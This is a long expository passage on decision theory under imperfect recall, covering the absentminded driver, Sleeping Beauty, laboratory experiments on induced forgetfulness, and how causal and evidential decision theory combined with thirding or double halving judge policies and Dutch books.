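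One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on where the payoff scale starts. If every payoff in the driver's problem rises by 1, the ratio drops from 3 to 5 ÷ 7/3, or about 2.1, although he faces the same decision. The difference between the two values stays at 8/3. Computing the ratio is also NP-hard, even for a single agent. When only some of the lost information can be restored, choosing what to restore is NP-hard too, even given optimal policies for every version of the tree.

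### Absentminded drivers in the laboratory

To test these problems on people, experimenters must make participants forget. In *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, Huck and Müller (2000) argued that standard methods of experimental economics cannot do this. They instead tested Itzhak Gilboa's model, in which two people who receive the same payoff each control one exit. Neither knows which exit is theirs or whether the other has already chosen. When participants kept changing partners, their behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium that matches the driver's ex ante optimal policy.

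Deck and Sarangi (2006) report in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* that pairs who stayed together instead settled into a pattern in which one partner left and the other continued. Because the exits were assigned by chance, this works like the friend's shuffled cards, with the partners in place of the cards. Repeated play gave the partners a way to act differently from each other that a lone driver doesn't have.

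Deck and Sarangi tried to induce actual forgetting by dividing people's attention. Their 54 participants, students at the University of Arkansas, used handheld devices in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, they chose "exit" or "stay" on a road map while matching letters for money. Each map came up twice, with the first choice applying to its first exit and the second choice to its second exit. In a later test of which maps they had seen, participants averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, where guessing would give 7.

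One map had payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, which are the original driver's payoffs plus 1. Of the 51 people who answered both times, 51% chose "exit" twice and 22% chose "stay" twice. Another 14% chose "exit" and then "stay", and 14% chose "stay" and then "exit", which earned the payoff of 5. So about 65% left at the first exit, the worst outcome on the map, compared with a third under the best independent policy. The average payoff works out at about 1.8, less than the 2 they would have earned by always staying.

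Participants had no random device in this phase, but they could randomise in the sense of answering differently on the two occasions. In a later planning phase, they had to make one choice for both exits. On the same map, 54% planned to stay but had left at the first exit in the earlier phase. This is weak evidence that people change their minds on the road, because the two phases allowed different policies. Someone following the best random policy would also sometimes leave at the first exit, and would still plan to stay if only deterministic plans were available. About 64% also left at the first exit on a map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, where always staying is best even if randomising is possible, so something besides a conflict between plan and action must have led people to exit.

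In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan ran a larger experiment that gave people the same random device in both stages. The 144 participants, students in Jena, filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it. In the planning stage, they chose one urn for both exits. In the action stage, they chose an urn each time a map appeared. They were under no time pressure, but forgot because they saw 72 similar maps, each shown twice.

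In two of the four versions, the first urn applied to the first exit and the second urn to the second. In the other two, the computer matched urns to exits at random, so remembering a map didn't help participants tell which exit they were at. Half the versions also asked participants to guess which exit they were at. The table shows the average probability of continuing for payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, for which the best probability is 67%.

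| Version | When planning | At the exits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exits in order, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Exits in order, no guesses | 77% | 53% |
| Exits at random, with guesses | 74% | 69% |
| Exits at random, no guesses | 80% | 76% |

Levati and colleagues used ten sets of payoffs for which randomising is optimal. In all ten, and in every version, people were less inclined to continue at the exits than when planning. The difference was statistically significant in 37 of the 40 comparisons. On average, the probability of continuing fell to 69% of the planned figure when the exits came in order, and to 85% when they came at random. The 85% figure is the cleaner evidence because, when exits came in order, a map seen late in the session was probably on its second appearance, so participants could reasonably exit more often then.

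The change sometimes helped. In the third row of the table, people planned to continue too often, and their choices at the exits were closer to the best policy. A driver who continued with probability 44% at both exits would earn only about 1.1 less than one who kept to 78%, on a payoff scale where the best policy is worth 13.3.

Participants also treated their guesses as knowledge. In the third version, their guesses about which exit they were at were no more accurate than chance. Yet with these payoffs, they continued with probability 75% when they guessed they were at the first exit and 59% when they guessed they were at the second.

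## Checking the policy with causal decision theory

Many people in these experiments departed from their plans once they reached an exit. Whether a rational driver has reason to do this depends on how he evaluates an act on the road. Under causal decision theory (CDT), he holds his other choices fixed, so he must first make an assumption about them. The usual approach is to assume he follows some policy and ask whether he would gain by departing from it once.

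### The test

1. Assume that the agent follows a given policy at every visit.
2. At each information set that it can reach under the policy, divide the expected number of visits to each decision point by the expected number of visits to the whole set. The results are the agent's credences about which point it is at.
3. For each action, find the expected payoff at each point if the agent takes that action there and follows the policy at all its other visits. The average of these payoffs, weighted by the credences, is the action's causal value.
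4. The policy is ratifiable if, at each of these sets, every action that it uses has the highest causal value available.

The second step is generalised thirding, which Piccione and Rubinstein justify by long-run frequencies. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 and makes the trip many times, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Three fifths of the exits he reaches are therefore first exits, so his credence in being at the first exit is 3/5.

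Leaving now gets him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its causal value is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues now at the first exit, he leaves at the second with probability 1/3 and otherwise reaches the motel, for an average payoff of 2. If he continues at the second exit, he gets 1. The causal value of continuing is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two actions tie, so the policy is ratifiable.

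Tossing a fair coin at every exit fails the test. If the driver expects to follow this policy, his credences are 2/3 for the first exit and 1/3 for the second. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2, so he would rather continue at this exit.

### Why causal value matches the slope

To see how the test relates to the ex ante formula, write *x* for the probability of continuing and *y* for the probability of leaving, and treat them for the moment as separate variables. The driver's value is then

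V = 4xy + x².

*V* changes at the rate 4*x* as *y* increases and at the rate 4*y* + 2*x* as *x* increases. At *x* = 2/3 and *y* = 1/3, both rates are 8/3. The driver expects to reach 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 exits, so the causal value of each action is 8/3 divided by 5/3, or 8/5.

The same relation holds in any tree. Each path contributes a product of probabilities to V, with one factor for each move. By the product rule, the derivative with respect to an action's probability has one term for each time the path takes that action, with that one factor removed. What remains is the probability of reaching that decision point, times the probability of following the rest of the path once the agent has taken the action there, times the payoff. Adding up these terms over all paths gives, for each decision point, the expected number of visits times the expected payoff from taking the action there once. Therefore

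rate of change of V = expected visits to the set × causal value of the action.

Tewolde and colleagues state this as a lemma in their 2023 paper. The lemma also explains the slope S from Section 3, which equals the expected number of visits times the causal gain from one departure. For the driver who always continues, S is 2 because he visits two exits and, as shown below, gains 1 by departing once.

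The match is exact only for small changes to the policy, where the chance of deviating from it twice on the same path is negligible. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) warn that causal values can be unreasonable estimates for policies far from the assumed one. For example, a driver who always leaves would get 4 by continuing once, but only 1 by always continuing.

### Every optimal policy is ratifiable

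Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable when the agent may randomise independently. Suppose an optimal policy used some action while another had a higher causal value. Moving a little probability from the first to the second would raise V, so the policy would not have been optimal.

The proof requires both thirding and the ability to shift a small amount of probability from one action to another. Under generalised double halving, the driver who continues with probability 2/3 gives credence 2/3 to being at the first exit, because he divides the probability of a two-exit trip equally between its exits. If he still expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the next exit, continuing now has an expected payoff of 5/3 and leaving has 4/3, so the optimal policy fails the causal decision theory check.

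A halfer can instead revise the probability of the coin's result given that this is the first exit. Schwarz tries this in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, using a version of the problem in which home is worth 1 and everything else 0. The best policy in advance is to toss a fair coin, which is worth ¼. But by Schwarz's formula, continuing outright is worth 3/8 to a driver who expects to toss that coin. The post gives ½ because it leaves part of the formula unchanged when the bias changes. No bias is stable on this approach.

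A policy can pass the test without being optimal. In the left-right tree, "left both times" is ratifiable because no single change improves it. A ratifiable policy can even be the worst one available. In the Section 3 problem where Beauty wakes three times and is paid for making the same choice every time, the worst policy is to toss a fair coin at each waking. If she expects to toss the coin at the other two wakings, both choices at the current one have the same causal value, so the coin is ratifiable.

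In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues prove that a policy is ratifiable exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum of V. The gradient methods in Section 4 search for such policies. Finding one to very high precision is still hard in the worst case, even with a single information set and no chance moves, though probably not as hard as finding the best policy. Deciding whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given value is NP-hard.

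### Action-optimality

Aumann and colleagues apply the same test to the driver under the name "action-optimality". Let *b* be the probability that he continues at the present exit and *c* the probability that he continues at the other one. With thirding credences, his expected payoff is

(4b + 4c − 6bc) / (1 + c).

For a fixed *c*, this increases with *b* when *c* is below 2/3 and decreases when *c* is above 2/3. So if he expects to continue with a probability below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if he expects a higher probability, he should leave for certain. He can do what he expects to do without losing anything only if *c* = 2/3, which is also the probability he would choose in the bar.

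Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox arose because they let the driver at an exit choose for later exits as well. With a credence of 3/5 in being at the first exit, he would then prefer to continue with probability only 1/3, which would raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Aumann and colleagues object that he can determine his action only at the exit where he is. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein identify action-optimality with what they had called the modified multiselves approach, which treats the driver at each exit as a separate self. They agree that it removes the conflict but see no compelling reason to make it the only reading of the problem.

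*Remarks on the absentminded driver* (Rabinowicz, 2003) also concludes that the danger of the driver abandoning his plan is only apparent. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends this approach to games with several players and proves that every finite game has equilibria of this kind. However, *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (Board) constructs a case in which the information sets no longer divide the decision points into separate groups and the best plan is not action-optimal.

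### The driver without a coin

Now suppose that the driver cannot randomise. If he always continues, he passes both exits on every trip, so he has credence ½ of being at each. Leaving now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1 wherever he is, so he would rather leave.

If he always leaves, continuing once is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0, as explained in Section 1, so he would rather continue. Neither of his deterministic policies is ratifiable.

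In Schwarz's terms, this is an unstable decision problem, one where deciding on either act makes the other look better. If the driver starts from the plan to continue and acts on the first comparison, he leaves. He expects a payoff of 2, but because he reasons the same way at every exit, he leaves at the first one and gets 0.

The table shows the results of the test for this driver and for some problems from Section 3. The three numbers after "driver" are the payoffs for taking the first exit, taking the second exit and driving on.

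| Problem | Assumed policy | Expected visits | Value of keeping to it | Value of departing once | Ratifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver 0, 4, 1 | Always continue | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Driver 0, 4, 1 | Always leave | 1 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Driver 0, 4, 3 | Always continue | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Shaw's Waking Game | Always Left | 2.5 | 160 | 180 | No |
| Shaw's Waking Game | Always Right | 2.5 | 200 | 180 | Yes |
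| Simulation test | Always bad | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Simulation test | Always good | 2.44 | 1 | 4.10 | No |

When the randomisation gap is zero, the best deterministic policy is also the best of all policies, so by Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem it is ratifiable. The driver's problem with payoffs 0, 4 and 3 is an example.

When the gap is positive, whether the best deterministic policy is ratifiable depends on the slope S. If some small departure from it raises V, as in the original driver's problem and Shaw's game, the policy is not ratifiable. If every small departure lowers V, as in the simulation test, the policy is ratifiable even though a randomised policy is better.

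In Shaw's game, always pressing Left is the better policy in advance, but only the policy of always pressing Right is ratifiable. Shaw took this as evidence against thirding. Conitzer replies that the same thing happens in the three-waking game from Section 3, which has no coin toss for halfers and thirders to disagree about. On this view, the problem is that Beauty cannot coordinate her actions across wakings.

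Conitzer strengthens the point with a variant in which Beauty plays the three-waking game with probability 99% and otherwise gets 100 for each press of Left. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left every time and earn more than she would with correct beliefs. So a higher payoff does not always show that an agent's credences are right.

### Bets that need no coordination

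This difficulty does not arise in the additive problems of Section 3, where chance alone determines the agent's visits and each visit contributes separately to the payoff. Conitzer proves that an agent using CDT and thirding always maximises its ex ante value in such problems, while a halfer using CDT sometimes does not.

An action's ex ante contribution, W, is the sum of its payoffs over all visits, each weighted by the chance probability of that visit. Under thirding, the agent's credence in each visit is that probability divided by the expected number of visits. The action's causal value is therefore W divided by the expected number of visits, which is the same for every action, so the action with the highest causal value also has the largest W. The agent does not need to assume a policy, because its other choices do not affect the comparison.

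In Conitzer's example from Section 3, where Left pays 3 on heads and Right pays 2 on tails, the best policy is to always choose Right. A thirder values Left at 1/3 × 3 = 1 and Right at 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, so chooses Right. A halfer values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so chooses Left.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) has a similar case. A passenger always reaches one intersection, reaches a second with probability ½, and cannot tell them apart. At each, he can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the trip ends at a particular place, which happens with probability ¼. At the start, a ticket is worth $25, less than its price. But the winning trips pass both intersections, so a thirder at an intersection gives them credence 1/3 and values the ticket at about $33. Buying at every intersection earns $5 per trip on average. A halfer would still value the ticket at $25 and refuse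 it.

Conitzer also concludes that if Beauty is a thirder who uses CDT, she will never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, provided she knows in advance which bets each situation brings and her choices affect neither her wakings nor the other bets. This is because she always chooses a policy with the highest expected payoff, and she could refuse every bet. Conitzer doesn't regard this as a final argument for thirding, since a halfer may reply that once Beauty is awake, she need not care about maximising her payoff as judged on Sunday.

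### A sure loss

Outside additive problems, an agent that insists on a ratifiable deterministic policy can incur a loss, not just miss a gain. Suppose, for example, that Beauty wakes exactly twice, cannot tell the wakings apart, and chooses A, B or C each time. Her payoff does not depend on the order of her choices.

| Choice at one waking | A at the other | B at the other | C at the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
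| A | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −5 |

If she expects to choose A at the other waking, her best choice now is C, which gives her 1 instead of 0. If she expects C, her best choice is A, which gives her 1 instead of −5. If she expects B, her best choice is B, which gives her −1 instead of −2. "Always B" is therefore her only ratifiable deterministic policy, even though it always gives her −1 and "always A" would give her 0.

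Her credences about which waking it is don't matter, because the payoffs are symmetrical. The problem also involves no chance. She knows that she will pay 1 and that she could adopt a policy that costs nothing, but she rejects that policy because she would be tempted to depart from it.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) allow randomised policies partly because CDT with a ratifiability requirement "does not work well when randomisation is not possible". For simpler cases of this failure, they cite earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on imperfect recall.

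### How much a coin helps

Their other reason for allowing randomisation is that a random device is often available. With one, Beauty can choose A with probability 6/7 and C with probability 1/7. This is her best policy, worth 1/7. It is ratifiable because, if she follows it, A and C are both worth 1/7 and B is worth −2.

But "always B" is still ratifiable too. If she expects B at the other waking, any chance of A or C now only lowers her payoff. A third ratifiable policy mixes all three actions and is worth about −1.32. So having a coin guarantees that at least one good policy is ratifiable, but she still has to compare the ex ante values of the ratifiable policies.

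The device must also produce suitable probabilities. A driver who can toss a fair coin only once at each exit has three policies, none of them ratifiable. If he can toss it repeatedly, he can continue with probability exactly 2/3 by tossing twice, starting again if he gets two tails, exiting if he gets two heads, and continuing otherwise.

For an agent with no random device at all, pointing out that a coin would solve the problem is no help.

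Agents that do have a coin also face a puzzle. At the driver's best policy, leaving, continuing and any mixture of the two are all worth 8/5. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, asks why he should then do what the coin indicates. He has no reason to prefer tossing the coin to leaving outright, and he knows that the same will be true at any other exit, so it is unclear how he can be certain that he continues with probability 2/3. If he is unsure, the tie may break. If he expects to continue with probability 0.6, continuing is better by 0.25, and if he expects 0.7, leaving is better by about 0.12.

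His reason to use the coin seems to come from the bar, where 2/3 was better than the alternatives. At the exit, he only needs to have no reason to change his mind. This explains why a driver with a plan can keep to it, but it doesn't help a driver who wakes up at an exit without ever having made one. Once he expects to use 2/3, the causal comparison at the exit doesn't favour it over the other options.

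The tie also concerns only the actions on offer, and 8/5 is a poor guide to what the drive is worth. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Joseph Halpern and Grove noticed that the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at more than that as soon as he reaches an exit. The value rises because thirding gives extra weight to trips that reach both exits, and these have better endings. This could mislead him. Suppose he may also stop at each exit for a payoff of 1.5. If he expects to follow the coin, he refuses, because 1.5 is less than 8/5. But judged in advance, always stopping is worth 1.5, which is more than the coin's 4/3.

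### Is ratifiability too much to ask?

A defender of CDT could give up the requirement that an act still look best once the agent knows it has chosen that act. In its usual form, CDT requires only that an agent take the act with the highest causal value given its current beliefs.

This makes Beauty's payoff less predictable and possibly worse, because it depends on which mistaken expectation she starts with. If she expects to choose A at the other waking, she chooses C. She reasons the same way both times, so she gets −5, the worst payoff in the table. If she expects to choose C, she chooses A both times and gets 0.

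She could instead keep adjusting her expectation until it settles. Schwarz explains this with a man who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, a very good predictor, waits in the city where he predicts the man will be. If the man is 60% confident that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer, so he should become less confident that he will go. At 50% the two cities look equally dangerous, and he has no reason to adjust further.

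A driver without a coin settles on a credence of 2/3 that he will continue. Both acts then have an expected value of 8/5, so CDT permits either. But he will do the same thing at both exits, so he gets 1 if he continues and 0 if he leaves. He could easily have ranked the two acts this way in the bar.

Another response is to blame CDT itself. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue against the theory using other cases in which its followers knowingly lose money. Conitzer, writing earlier about Beauty, grants that such examples may help the theory's opponents but is not willing to dismiss CDT because of them.

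Beauty's sure loss seems to count against using CDT with a ratifiability requirement when an agent cannot randomise. C looks better than A only because choosing A at one waking and C at the other gives a payoff of 1, and she knows that no deterministic policy produces that combination. A causal theorist can correctly answer that her present choice still has no influence on the other waking. But Piccione and Rubinstein ask why she should regard a change of action as "no evidence about future behavior" when she knows that identical circumstances will recur. If she did treat it as evidence, she would compare 0 for A, −1 for B and −5 for C, and choose A.

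## Checking the policy with evidential decision theory

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its present choice as evidence about its choices on other visits. Schwarz notes that the same reasoning will be available to it there. The driver therefore values continuing at 1, as explained in Section 1. If he leaves here, he would also have left at any earlier exit, so this must be the first one, and he gets 0. He therefore continues, which is also what he would have decided in the bar.

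Tewolde and colleagues state the general rule that an agent evaluating an action at an information set supposes that it takes the same action at every visit to that set, past and future, and follows its assumed policy at all other sets. If it chooses at random, it supposes that it uses the same probabilities at every visit but draws separately each time. A driver who tosses a coin at one exit expects to toss a coin with the same odds at the other, and the two tosses may land differently.

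A policy is stable under EDT if, at every information set it reaches, no such change looks better to the agent than keeping to the policy. How good a change looks can depend on the agent's beliefs about its situation, and philosophers disagree about what those beliefs should be.

### What Beauty should believe when she wakes

Most of this disagreement concerns the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, traces an early version to Zuboff and notes that Piccione and Rubinstein's paper on the absent-minded driver contains an essentially identical problem. Adam Elga gave the problem its usual form in 2000.

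Elga argued for the thirding view, that on waking, Beauty should have credence 1/3 in heads. If the coin landed tails, her Monday and Tuesday wakings feel the same, so she should give them equal credence. If she learns that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the experimenters could wait until after Monday's waking to toss the coin. She must then give each of the three possible wakings credence 1/3.

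David Lewis replied that the answer is 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. He also thought that if she then learns it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3. Double halvers reject this and keep the credence at 1/2 both times. Generalised double halving extends their view to other problems. The agent considers every course of events that enters its present information set at least once, and gives each one its prior probability, rescaled so that the total is 1. A course that enters the set twice gets no extra weight.

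The dispute continues. Schwarz (2025) investigates which credences would maximise the expected accuracy of Beauty's beliefs, and Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that a defence of Lewis's position based on expected accuracy fails. The choice of policy, though, depends on how a belief combines with a decision theory.

### Why double halving agrees with the plan

An agent that follows EDT with double halving ranks its options at an information set exactly as it would have ranked them in advance. To see why, take a policy that reaches the set with probability ρ. Let V(a) be the ex ante value of the policy that does *a* at every visit to the set and otherwise matches the original, where *a* can be an action or a list of action probabilities.

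Some paths never enter the set. Together they contribute an amount K to V(a), so the paths that do enter it contribute V(a) − K. Double halving divides the prior probability of each of these paths by ρ. The expected payoff of *a*, as judged from within the set, is therefore

E(a) = (V(a) − K) / ρ.

Neither K nor ρ depends on *a*. The paths in K never use the agent's choice at this set. Whether the agent ever reaches this set depends only on chance and its choices elsewhere, because it cannot act at the set before its first visit. Its choice there may affect how often it returns, but that doesn't change ρ. So any *a* that maximises E(a) also maximises V(a).

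For the driver, ρ is 1 and K is 0, so the two values are equal. Suppose instead that half the time his car doesn't start and he stays at the bar, for a payoff of 2. If he continues with probability *c* at each exit, his expected payoff in advance is 1 + ½(4c − 3c²). At an exit he knows that the car started, so he expects 4c − 3c². These values differ, but the same *c* maximises both.

It follows that if an agent can choose only deterministically, its best deterministic policy is always stable under EDT with double halving. If a change at one information set looked better to the agent there, it would also raise the ex ante value, and the policy would not have been the best. Under causal decision theory (CDT), such an agent may have no good policy that it can keep to, as the examples of the driver and the Beauty who was sure to lose 1 showed.

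The proof requires the agent to revise its beliefs for each action it considers. Piccione and Rubinstein presented their paradox without this step. Their driver plans to continue, so on the road he gives each exit credence ½. He keeps that credence while he considers leaving, so leaving seems to be worth 2, as it did under CDT. They correctly observe that the paradox arises with either thirding or double halving, since both give each exit credence ½ if he always continues. But under EDT, leaving is evidence that he is at the first exit, so the apparent gain disappears.

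The Section 3 example with the value α²β + 3α(1 − α)(1 − β) needs the same correction. The best policy there is to go left everywhere, even if the agent may randomise. The agent visits the first information set twice and gives each visit credence ½. Going right at both sets then seems to be worth 1.5, because the agent would get 3 if this were the second visit, but an agent that always goes right never makes a second visit.

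### Where the EDT check falls short

The check covers one information set at a time, so "left both times" remains stable in the left-right tree, just as it was ratifiable under CDT. Allowing random choices doesn't always help. In the example with the actions L, C, R, X and Y, Tewolde and colleagues show that choosing R and Y is stable, because the agent can improve on it only by changing its choices at both information sets at once.

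Checking a policy with evidential decision theory is like checking for a Nash equilibrium in a game with one player for each information set, where all players receive the same payoff. A policy is stable if no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. The PLS result in Section 4 concerns these stable policies, so even finding one can be hard.

In a problem with a single information set, there are no other sets to coordinate with, so a policy is stable only if it is optimal among the policies allowed. If the agent can randomise independently, EDT with double halving therefore detects improvements that the causal test misses. In the simulation test from Section 3, for example, "always bad" is ratifiable under CDT, but an EDT agent compares whole rules for the set and switches to taking the good action with probability 0.55.

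By the same reasoning, the driver gives up his deterministic policy as soon as he has a suitable coin, because continuing with probability 2/3 is better whether he evaluates it at the exit or at the bar.

When randomising is allowed, the agent must test random departures as well as each action separately. Suppose the agent in the five-action example plans to choose C and X. Switching to L at every visit, or to R at every visit, would earn nothing, but tossing a fair coin between L and R at each visit would earn 1.25 on average. CDT with thirding endorses C because departing at a single visit earns nothing.

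Tewolde and colleagues prove that for an agent that can randomise, every ex ante optimal policy is stable under EDT with double halving, and every policy stable in this sense is ratifiable under CDT with thirding. The second result fails for an agent that cannot randomise, because "always continue" is then stable under EDT but not ratifiable under CDT.

### What goes wrong with thirding

Combining EDT with thirding counts repeated visits twice over. Consider the Section 3 bet that Beauty can accept at every waking, winning 1 each time on tails and losing 3 on heads. Under EDT, accepting now means accepting at both wakings on tails, for a total of 2. If her credence in tails is 2/3, she expects

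1/3 × (−3) + 2/3 × 2 = 1/3,

so she accepts. But always accepting is worth −½ in advance. She has counted the second waking once in her credence and again in the payoff. With double halving she counts it only in the payoff, and with CDT and thirding only in the credence. Both of those agents refuse the bet.

Let N be the number of visits to the information set in a course of events and U the total payoff. Under EDT with thirding, the agent maximises the expected value of N × U divided by the expected value of N. If N is the same in every course, this equals the expected payoff, so thirding does no harm. Otherwise, it gives too much weight to courses with many visits.

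An agent who cannot randomise can make this mistake too. In Shaw's Waking Game, always pressing Left is the better policy when judged in advance, but a thirder who follows EDT presses Right. Her credence in heads is 1/5, so she values Left at 1/5 × 400 + 4/5 × 100 = 160 and Right at 200.

For the driver with a coin, the result depends on how he handles his credences. Piccione and Rubinstein take them from the policy that he expects to follow. If this policy continues with probability *c*, thirding gives credence 1/(1 + c) to the first exit. He then looks for the best probability *b* to use at this exit and any later one. At the first exit, *b* is worth 4b − 3b². At the second, it is worth 4 − 3b. Weighting these by his credences, he finds that the best choice is

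b = (4 − 3c) / 6.

If he expects to use the optimal coin, with *c* = 2/3, he prefers 1/3. If he expects 1/3, he prefers 1/2, and if he expects 1/2, he prefers 5/12. The changes get smaller, and the probability settles at 4/9, the only value he does not want to change. In advance, this policy has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 from the optimal coin and also less than the 1.25 from a fair one. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Lipman also describes an approach that leads to this policy, in which the driver assumes that whatever rule he picks now will apply at every later exit.

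Schwarz points out that a consistent evidential driver should let his credence in being at the first exit depend on the *b* that he is considering. With thirding, the expected payoff is then

(8b − 6b²) / (1 + b),

which is highest at *b* ≈ 0.53. The driver expects about 1.67 from this coin, but its value in advance is only about 1.28. Replacing thirding with halving gives back the original formula, 4b − 3b², and Schwarz takes this as a reason to prefer halving. Double halving also removes the jump in value described in the last section: a driver who follows the best coin expects 4/3 in the bar and still expects 4/3 at an exit.

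The table compares the combinations. Beauty accepts a bet that pays her 1 per acceptance on tails if its loss on heads is below the limit in the last column. The right limit, judged in advance, is 2.

| Theory and belief | Driver without a coin | Driver with any coin he likes | Beauty's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT, thirding | No ratifiable policy | Continues with probability 2/3, worth 1.333 | 2 |
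| CDT, double halving | No ratifiable policy | Continues with probability 0.74, worth 1.316 | 1 |
| EDT, double halving | Always continues, worth 1 | Continues with probability 2/3, worth 1.333 | 2 |
| EDT, thirding, credences from the expected policy | No stable policy | Continues with probability 4/9, worth 1.185 | 4 |
| EDT, thirding, credences revised with the act | Always continues, worth 1 | Continues with probability 0.53, worth 1.275 | 4 |

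The figure of 0.74 depends on the assumption that a halfer gives the present toss its ordinary odds. If he instead revises those odds, as in the alternative approach from the last section, there may be no stable coin.

Only CDT with thirding and EDT with double halving give the right answer both for the bets and for the driver with a coin. If the driver has no coin, only EDT with double halving still gives him a policy he can keep to.

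### Which combinations lead to sure losses

Philosophers often test beliefs by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock proposed one against halfers in 2004. Beauty can bet 15 on tails on Sunday and 10 on heads at each waking, all at even odds. If she accepts every bet and the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10, for a net loss of 5. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

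A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair, so a small bonus makes her accept them all. But a halfer who follows EDT expects to lose 20 on tails if she takes the waking bet, so she values it at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and refuses it.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* makes a similar calculation but argues that Beauty should not follow EDT. On this view, a negative figure shows only that accepting would be bad news, and she should consider what accepting would cause. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) instead uses EDT to defend halving and argues that CDT does not suit Beauty's problem.

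The most general result is in Briggs's 2009 dissertation, *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, a chapter of which appeared in 2010 as *Putting a Value on Beauty*. Briggs requires that Beauty know the terms on which she will receive offers. This rules out a proposed Dutch book against thirders that includes a bet available only on Monday, because she could infer from the offer that it is Monday. Hitchcock had suggested that the bookmaker sleep and wake when Beauty does, and forget what she forgets, so that he doesn't know more than she does.

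Under these conditions, halfers who follow CDT and thirders who follow EDT can both face a sure loss. Beauty's bet from Section 3 illustrates the second case. Suppose that on Sunday she can also take a bet that pays 2.6 on heads and costs 2.5 on tails. Its expected value is positive, so she accepts it. As a thirder who follows EDT, she then accepts the Section 3 bet at every waking. On heads she wins 2.6 and loses 3, and on tails she loses 2.5 and wins 2, so she loses money either way.

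As explained in the last section, thirders who follow CDT are safe. Halfers who follow EDT are also safe, because they accept the same bets. Let P be the prior probability of a course of events, N the number of wakings in it, and X the bet's payoff at each waking. The halfer gives the course credence P and expects to receive N × X in it. The thirder gives it credence proportional to P × N and counts only the present X. Both accept exactly when the sum of P × N × X over all courses is positive, that is, when accepting at every waking has a positive expected value on Sunday.

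### Rooms that differ only in colour

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) drops this assumption. In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering Monday. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

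Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The table shows her net gains if she accepts every bet.

| When she bets | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the experiment | 22 | −20 |
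| In a white or black room | −24, once | 9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The first bet has a positive expected value, so she accepts it. If she wakes in a white room, three equally likely sequences remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that she should give each sequence a credence of 1/3. Under CDT, the second bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses it.

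Under EDT, she reasons that the bet works the same way in black and white rooms, so if she accepts in a white room she also accepts in a black one. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She does the same in a black room, and so loses 2 for certain.

The formula E(a) = (V(a) − K) / ρ shows her mistake. The white room is an information set that she reaches with probability ρ = ¾, and K is the contribution from the only sequence without a white room, black then grey. The proof treated K as fixed, but if accepting in white rooms means accepting in black ones too, K falls from 0 to ¼ × (−24) = −6. Accepting everywhere is worth −3 in advance, but from the white room she values it at (−3 + 6) / ¾ = 4, because she counts what she would win in black rooms and leaves out the one sequence in which a black room costs her money.

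An evidential theorist could reply that a choice in a white room should not count as evidence about black rooms. Tewolde and colleagues' definition of stability has this effect because it holds the agent's choices at other information sets fixed, so the result about the best deterministic policy still holds. Conitzer finds the restriction unreasonable as a general rule about evidence. If we see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. Beauty might even know from a brain scan that the colour of the room has no influence on her decisions. Conitzer seems right, because although the restriction makes the theory more stable, nothing in the idea of acting on one's evidence supports it.

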